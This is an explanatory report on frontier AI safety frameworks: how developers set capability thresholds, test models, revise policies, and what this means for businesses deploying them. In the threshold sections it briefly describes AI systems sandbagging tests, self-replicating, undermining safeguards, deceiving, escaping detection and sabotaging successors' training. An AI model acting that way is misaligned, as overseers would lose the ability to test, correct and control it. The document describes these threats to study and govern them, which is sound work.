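# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the guidance available to businesses that deploy the models

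## What a safety framework is, and who relies on it

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains highly capable AI models explains how it checks them for severe dangers and what it does about any it finds. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what current models can do. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. The current editions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are each about twenty pages long. They describe tests for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and the protections the companies apply if a model has those abilities.

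Far more companies use these models than train them, and they depend on procedures that they did not write and may never have read.

### From the developer to the shop

Suppose a *frontier developer*, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, finishes a new model. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's filters, so many developers keep the weights on guarded machines and sell access to the model. A cloud company resells that access to a software firm, which uses the model to build a customer-service assistant. A bicycle shop with eight employees subscribes to the assistant, gives it the shop's opening hours and return terms, lets it look up orders, and puts it on the shop's website.

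The software firm and the shop are both *deployers*, businesses that use or build on a model they did not train. Some laws treat the firm that builds the product differently from the shop that only uses it. Deployers' options for managing risk differ a good deal from the developer's. The developer can test the model with its filters off, retrain it, or decide not to release it. The software firm chooses which model to buy, writes the standing instructions, and can add filters. The shop decides what the assistant may look up, whether it may issue a refund without a person's approval, and when to switch it off.

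The shop's staff cannot inspect the model's weights and will not test it for knowledge of pathogens. The shop relies entirely on the developer for protection against dangers of that kind, and so does everyone else, because the chat window on the shop's website gives strangers another way to reach the model.

### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

Most frameworks rest on that one conditional rule. The "if" part describes what a model can do, so the rule can apply before anyone is harmed. Writing the rule down early also matters, because a company with a finished, valuable model has commercial reasons to decide that the danger is small.

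OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls "High" needs safeguards before release. At the next level, "Critical", it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, so the framework's stronger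 safeguards now applied.

Applying the rule requires a procedure, and most of the field's terms refer to parts of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides this procedure into five stages.

1. **Identifying risks.** The company writes *threat models*. A threat model is a specific account of how a model could lead to a given harm, and through whom. From it the company derives a *capability threshold*, the described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm.
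2. **Testing the model against the thresholds.** This takes *elicitation*, the effort made to draw out the best performance the model can give. A half-hearted test can make a model look weak when a determined attacker would find it strong.
3. **Applying safeguards.** A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk; many sources use the word "mitigation". Google DeepMind sorts them into security measures, which stop people from stealing or altering the weights, and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it.
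4. **Assessing what is left.** *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind also prepares a *safety case*: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
5. **Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.** One consideration here is *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose.

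The last stage makes the rule less strict than its one-line version. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. The safeguards required for a given ability can therefore depend on what competitors have already released. Google DeepMind also concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

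Developers report the results in other documents. A *system card*, released with a model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also periodically publishes a *risk report*, an assessment of the overall risk from its models.

### How twelve companies came to publish one

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to May 17, 2024.

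Later that month, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and apply the necessary safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit.

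METR's March 2025 edition of the same study already counted twelve published frameworks, and the count was still twelve in December. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories at that time that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

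The companies that did publish frameworks have kept revising them. Anthropic has issued nine editions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes are clarifications, but some alter what the company has promised to do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats in question did not depend on employees stealing the weights. By contrast, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for three kinds of capability in April 2026, and that its change log links the increase to insider threats, among others.

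Companies sometimes revise their frameworks after using them. After its framework's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its version history. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. An outsider could see the same change as a relaxation. Because frameworks change, a business that cites one in a contract or risk assessment should also cite the version.

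### What the twelve have in common

The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
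| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updates | 12 | none |

Six companies' frameworks include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's includes four. Two of the elements are commitments to halt deployment and to halt development. A company that halts deployment keeps a model off the market until its safeguards are ready, but can keep improving it in the meantime. A company that halts development stops that work as well. Only these six companies commit to both, and Cohere commits to neither.

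These numbers show which topics each company wrote about, not how strict the text is or whether the company follows it. The accountability row counts stated intentions to set up oversight, which can mean anything from an internal committee to an outside audit. I would put more weight on the lower counts. Every company wrote about oversight and updates, but a third named no condition under which they would stop developing a model, and five did not commit to testing it at full capability.

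METR also counted versions of frameworks that two of the companies have since replaced. Its entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2, which came before a 2026 rewrite that separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

### The editions in force

Of the three best-known frameworks, Anthropic's was still listed as version 3.4 on December 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's newest version in late September was 3.1, according to Rijo.

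OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less settled. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds to Astra in September 2026. But Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document with a confusingly similar name, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework there as still the foundation.

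For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table gives the documents that METR listed in December 2025. Anyone relying on one of these documents should check the company's site for a later edition.

| Developer | Framework | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
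| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As listed in December 2025 |

### The harms that the frameworks leave out

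The best-known frameworks are deliberately narrow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk, by which the company means harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. One of its thresholds concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic also considers other risks important but handles them elsewhere, for example in its Usage Policy, which customers must follow. Google DeepMind likewise leaves risks below its "significant" and "severe" levels to its other safety practices.

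The bicycle shop's AI assistant might promise a refund that the shop does not offer, show one customer another's address, or tell someone that a cracked fork is safe to ride. None of these failures comes near a capability threshold, and a model that passed every test in its developer's framework could make all of them.

The harms differ in both scale and cause. A capability threshold works because some harms require a rare ability, so a developer can test for the ability and act when it appears. The shop's problems require no rare ability. They depend on what the shop connected the assistant to, what it told the assistant about returns, and whether a person checks the answers, and the developer sees little of that. A model that is alarmingly good at finding security flaws may also be adequate for answering questions about inner tubes, provided the developer's safeguards hold.

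Two of the twelve frameworks, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, come closer to a deployer's concerns. METR notes that both companies emphasize risks specific to a field of use, not only catastrophe. Cohere's framework includes illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, and NVIDIA's risk categories vary with a model's intended use and autonomy. METR counts neither framework as having capability thresholds. With only two cases, that may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if everyday harms depend more on the setting than on the model's peak ability.

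A deployer therefore relies on the developer's framework for catastrophic risks and needs something else for ordinary ones. The framework's steps (describe the harm, set a limit, test, add safeguards, decide whether to go ahead) do not obviously require a laboratory or apply only to catastrophic harms. But some may not work for a business that cannot see inside the model and has perhaps one employee to spare for the job, so each step needs to be considered separately.

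## Choosing the risks and writing the thresholds

Developers can't test a model for every way it might hurt someone, so before testing starts they have to decide which harms to track and which model capabilities would make each one likely. They list the possible severe harms, build a threat model for each, work out the minimum capability that the threat model requires, and turn that into a capability threshold of a sentence or two.

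The hard part is finding the minimum ability that the harm requires. If a company sets the threshold above that, a model can become dangerous without reaching it. If the threshold is too low, the company will restrict models that pose little danger.

### How a threat model becomes a threshold

Very few of the people who might want to kill thousands with a disease or a poison are able to do it. A threat model for biological and chemical weapons therefore has to cover what stops the rest and how an AI model could remove that obstacle. Anthropic gives two explanations and sets a threshold for each.

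The obstacle to making known kinds of weapons is a lack of technical skill, so the threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. New weapons are harder to develop because few people have the expertise. Anthropic imagines a program with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top universities, which would normally still have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold for new weapons if the team could use it in place of the specialist and complete the project, from design to release.

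Both descriptions specify who the attacker is, what the attacker is trying to do and how bad the result could be. They also need a point of comparison, because a library or a search engine helps an attacker too. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help to what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world in which the best available models are those of 2023.

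A later baseline makes a threshold harder to reach, because more of the model's help counts as normal. But all three baselines are fixed, so the thresholds do not rise each time the public gets a better model. A company takes competitors' models into account only later, when it considers marginal risk.

### OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk

Most possible harms never get a threshold. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

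1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools such as those of 2021.
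5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would undo it.

Under the measurability criterion, a risk can be left off the list because nobody knows how to test for it yet, however dangerous it is. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, the Research Categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. It has five entries: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests (known as sandbagging), surviving and copying itself without help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI has promised to develop threat models and tests for these areas, but the categories have no High or Critical level.

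Persuasion is on neither list. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked it, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying it did not fit the new criteria. A slow shift in public opinion would indeed be unlikely to meet the fifth criterion. The AI commentator Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had to do its part.

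### Levels within a risk

OpenAI describes two levels for each tracked risk. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model enables people with basic training to create known threats. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the entire engineering process for a biological threat using lab equipment without human help.

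Google DeepMind instead divides its levels by the size of the harm. Its Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and the *Tracked Capability Levels* it added in April 2026 concern harm that is significant but not severe, which a less capable model might cause. There are two tracked levels so far. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant attack. The other covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the setting the model is running in). A model reaches it when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

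Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its Critical levels because a model might improve enough to cross a Critical level before the next full round of testing. The alert thresholds do not describe a lesser harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and EU law, has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control over a model. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is much higher, starting at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

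The lower casualty figure has mostly not led to lower thresholds. For weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical descriptions almost word for word, and Tier 1 covers models that add little to public sources or known methods. The same abilities may lead to both sizes of harm, but the figure still seems to have had little influence on where OpenAI set the thresholds.

### The thresholds compared

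The table paraphrases the thresholds in the four documents. "Unknown flaws" are security holes the software's maker has not yet discovered, which specialists call zero-days.

| Risk | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make and use known weapons; separately, replaces scarce experts in developing new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a new one, or completes the whole process unaided | Tier 1: minimal advantage over public sources, or minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3: as High and Critical | Critical: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm. Tracked: same attackers, significant harm |
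| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | Tier 1: assists with known methods. Tiers 2 and 3: nearly as High and Critical | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
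| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Listed as a risk, but without tiers | Critical, exploratory: substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replaces the research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the rate of progress | High: like giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | No separate tiers; part of loss of control | Critical: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates; separately, automates the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
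| Loss of human control | Widely trusted systems with sensitive access, for which catastrophic sabotage is plausible | None; related abilities are Research Categories | Three tiers, from simple deception when prompted to escaping detection reliably; largely exploratory | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness that serious loss of control cannot be ruled out |

The companies agree most closely on biological weapons. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describe nearly the same help to nearly the same person, someone with basic scientific training.

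OpenAI and Anthropic differ sharply on cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its Critical level for this ability to Astra, while Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission odd but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own to warrant one. A customer comparing two developers therefore cannot treat "no threshold crossed" as a common standard, because two models equally capable of hacking could have different statuses depending on who made them.

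The companies disagree about whether a capability threshold is the right tool for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release is the best way to handle influence campaigns and similar harms. Google DeepMind has written a threshold, but labels it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Testing whether a model can change people's behavior "systematically and substantially" would be difficult, so OpenAI's position is reasonable for campaigns that leave traces in its own systems. Monitoring works less well for open-weight models, which other people can run where the developer can't observe them.

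The descriptions also vary in detail. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model gives "sufficient" help to cause additional harm at a severe scale, which leaves its staff to decide what is sufficient. OpenAI specifies the kind of target, the kind of flaw and how much a human may help. Two testers using OpenAI's wording would be more likely to agree, though they could still argue about what counts as a well-defended system.

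Anthropic's threshold for sabotage also stands out because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. A model reaches the threshold when an organization relies on it heavily and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the model has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals by subterfuge. The same model could therefore reach the threshold without further training if people came to trust it more. For now, Anthropic expects this mainly inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, but says the threshold may later apply to governments and other high-stakes settings.

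### Benchmark scores as thresholds

Two of the twelve companies have set numerical thresholds, while the others describe theirs in words. Magic, which builds AI for programming, based its 2024 threshold on LiveCodeBench, a public set of coding problems. If a Magic model solved more than half of them, the company would add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the model much further or releasing it. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, set two limits for releasing a system. The system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure.

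Scores are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test, and the company cannot easily dispute whether a result passes the threshold. But it is less clear how the scores relate to danger. A coding score is a rough sign of general ability and does not correspond to any particular attack. xAI's limits apply to how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so a model could meet them while knowing a great deal about pathogens, and a user who got past the safeguards could reach that knowledge.

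By early 2025, leading general-purpose models were also scoring well above Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, so a score chosen in 2024 could not have separated ordinary models from dangerous ones two years later. The threshold could still serve Magic's purpose of signaling when to start more serious testing.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic is concerned about any field where sudden progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. It currently tests models only for AI research, because progress there is easier to assess and because faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other threats.

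There are two ways to cross this threshold, and either is enough.

The first is replacement, which requires Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost. Google DeepMind's comparable level requires roughly equal costs and refers to "any team" of AI researchers at Google. That phrase could mean one team or every team, which would require very different levels of ability.

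The other way to reach the threshold is through acceleration. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued. This route matters because AI could transform the pace of research while people still did some of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for an argument that overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

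**The arithmetic.** "Twice the rate" means getting two years of progress in one. Progress compounds, so this is a bigger change than it may sound. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they make that year's gain ninefold:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in a row multiply to:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one, so the yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to 81-fold. A rise to 18-fold would not be enough. More generally, if a normal year multiplies the total by *g*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *g*².

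Automated researchers can improve algorithms, but they cannot quickly build data centers. If computing power in the example still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year to reach the 81-fold gain. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic research would have to go three times as fast to double overall progress. This is one reason that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, a distinction Anthropic makes explicitly.

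The threshold in the February version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, specified the rate of improvement. Anthropic described the edit as minor on its website, although the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better reflect what the company had intended.

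**The rewording in July 2026.** By then, another question had come up about how to treat progress that is steady or even slowing, but would be far slower without AI. With the same numbers, suppose ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), yet capabilities are improving no faster than before.

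Anthropic decided not to count this. If AI merely makes up for a slowdown, the trend may well continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of a dramatic feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Version 3.4 therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before those contributions began. In the example, progress would have to reach 81-fold. The company conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

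### Are the thresholds too vague, or too easy to move?

These descriptions depend heavily on the words "plausible", "substantially" and "significantly", and the person who decides whether they apply usually works for the company that wants to release the model. Even a threshold with a number in it can be hard to apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is 2 times, so actual progress could be well below or well above it.

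OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has similar problems. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing generational improvements five times as fast as in 2024 for several months in a row. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement for other models or said how many months "several" means. The critique also argues that the level would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is right if "several" means about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 speed gives 35 months of progress.

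The critique proposes a more precise rule, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a human two months. METR already publishes estimates of this kind, known as time horizons. But METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the underlying abilities are increasingly difficult to measure, which limits how precise the halt rule can be.

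Developers make a similar point in defense of descriptive thresholds. Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise an alarm well before a model had the ability that mattered. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for board approval in advance to make much sense. Anthropic's best task-based tests for AI research are no longer informative because models do too well on them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name. If Anthropic had written those tests into its policy as the threshold, it would now have to treat a maximum score as proof of danger or rewrite the rule.

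This is a good argument for keeping individual tests out of the threshold, but a weaker one for describing the threshold vaguely. OpenAI's cyber levels show that a company can be fairly specific about targets and human involvement without naming a test. Anthropic itself has said it might make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

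Companies can also rewrite a threshold when a model gets close to it. Mowshowitz expects them to do so, at least when a model technically crosses the threshold but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also thinks developers would probably treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold, even if it technically had not. This may lead to sensible decisions, but it gives up much of the benefit of agreeing on the rule in advance.

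Anthropic's 2026 changes offer some support for this worry. In April it chose the more demanding of two readings of its AI-research threshold. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which Mowshowitz thought now focused too narrowly on replacing scarce experts. In July it changed the AI-research threshold to exclude the case of AI offsetting a slowdown. Each change, at least as Anthropic or Mowshowitz described it, removed a way a model might have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold as of a date one week after the July edit took effect.

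Companies can have legitimate reasons to move a threshold, however. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to survive and replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it concluded that the levels of ability it had chosen did not warrant those safeguards, and made the ability a trigger for further testing instead. Mowshowitz acknowledges that companies that could never relax a rule would have a reason to write only weak ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the February rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, even if readers thought it was a binding promise.

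*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, four months after the July edit, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI-research threshold. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that Anthropic was simply moving the threshold out of reach. The company based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the acceleration route applies to progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. A threshold set as a fixed benchmark score could not have been met until a model achieved that score.

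## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

A company usually cannot test directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For example, no developer will run a trial to see whether a science graduate can build a working weapon with a model's help. Testers instead measure related skills, such as whether the model can spot the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, and then argue from the scores to the threshold. People who disagree about a result usually accept the scores but dispute the reasoning that connects them to the threshold.

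### From automated tests to a judgment

Companies start with automated tests because they can repeat them on many versions of a model. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores that high, OpenAI gathers evidence that is slower and more expensive to get. Specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model, and outside organizations run their own tests. Staff then weigh the results and the soundness of the tests in what the company calls a holistic judgment.

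The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate the first stage. OpenAI believes that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would struggle mainly with practical laboratory skills, including some that nobody writes down. Four tests cover those skills, and OpenAI based their passing scores, which it calls indicative thresholds, on how well human experts did.

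| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to decline some of these questions and a model that declines may still know the answer. This gives a cautious upper estimate. In the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra's 63% is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting its 16 refusals raises the score to 54, or 90%, and moves it from below the threshold to above it. OpenAI used the higher figure. Because Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, OpenAI treats it as High in biology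 as a precaution, but says that studies of people working in real laboratories might still change that conclusion.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have phrased the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too early. Good elicitation rules out testers' mistakes as an explanation. Testers give the model software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run programs and keep notes, along with plenty of computing time and several attempts. For dangerous subjects, they may use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has prepared so that it rarely refuses.

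Computing time alone can change a test's result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the usual caps on computing changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. The result can also depend on the number of attempts. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

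OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because attackers may have more time than the testers or may think of a better method a year later. Google DeepMind treats results the same way for most risks, but not for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. For AI research, it may also use evidence of how much its own research has sped up.

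### Ruling out an ability and showing that it is present

Suppose that making a weapon requires a person to fix failed experiments. If a model does very badly at this even after thorough elicitation, the company can rule out the threat that depends on the model's help with it. A good result doesn't show that the model makes the threat possible, because the person would also need materials, equipment and manual skill, and the model might not help with those. OpenAI likewise says that some of its tests can help rule out a threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it.

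To show that a model has an ability, a company needs a test much closer to the harm. This is feasible for computer attacks, because the company can put a real web browser in a laboratory and ask the model to break into it. In biology, the nearest equivalent is a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a study is slow, and the harmless task still differs from the dangerous one. This difference between the two fields probably explains why OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra's hacking in under four weeks, while its biology rating for Astra is still a precaution.

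### Alert levels and retesting

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds leave room for a model to improve between rounds of testing. When a model reaches a threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the Critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it makes sense if it was first set too cautiously, but this option also means that an alert commits the company to investigate, not to adopt any particular safeguard.

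How much room is enough depends on the pace of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates for hacking, which use the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. For a company that repeats its full tests every six months, the difference is large:

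- doubling every 8 months: 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 times longer by the next test
- doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times longer by the next test

An alert level based on the first estimate would have been too close to the threshold under the second estimate. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert levels when progress makes the buffer too small.

A company also has to decide when a changed model needs testing again. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To judge this, staff look at the model's size, origin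 and scores on general benchmarks after further training, and may run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

Improvement on general benchmarks is a reason to test a model for hacking ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees this ability emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of a real change.

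### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. These combined tighter security for the model's weights with stronger filters against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model could give a person with basic technical training significant help in making such a weapon. Opus 4 had improved enough on questions about these weapons that the company could no longer rule this out, though it had not concluded that the model could give such help.

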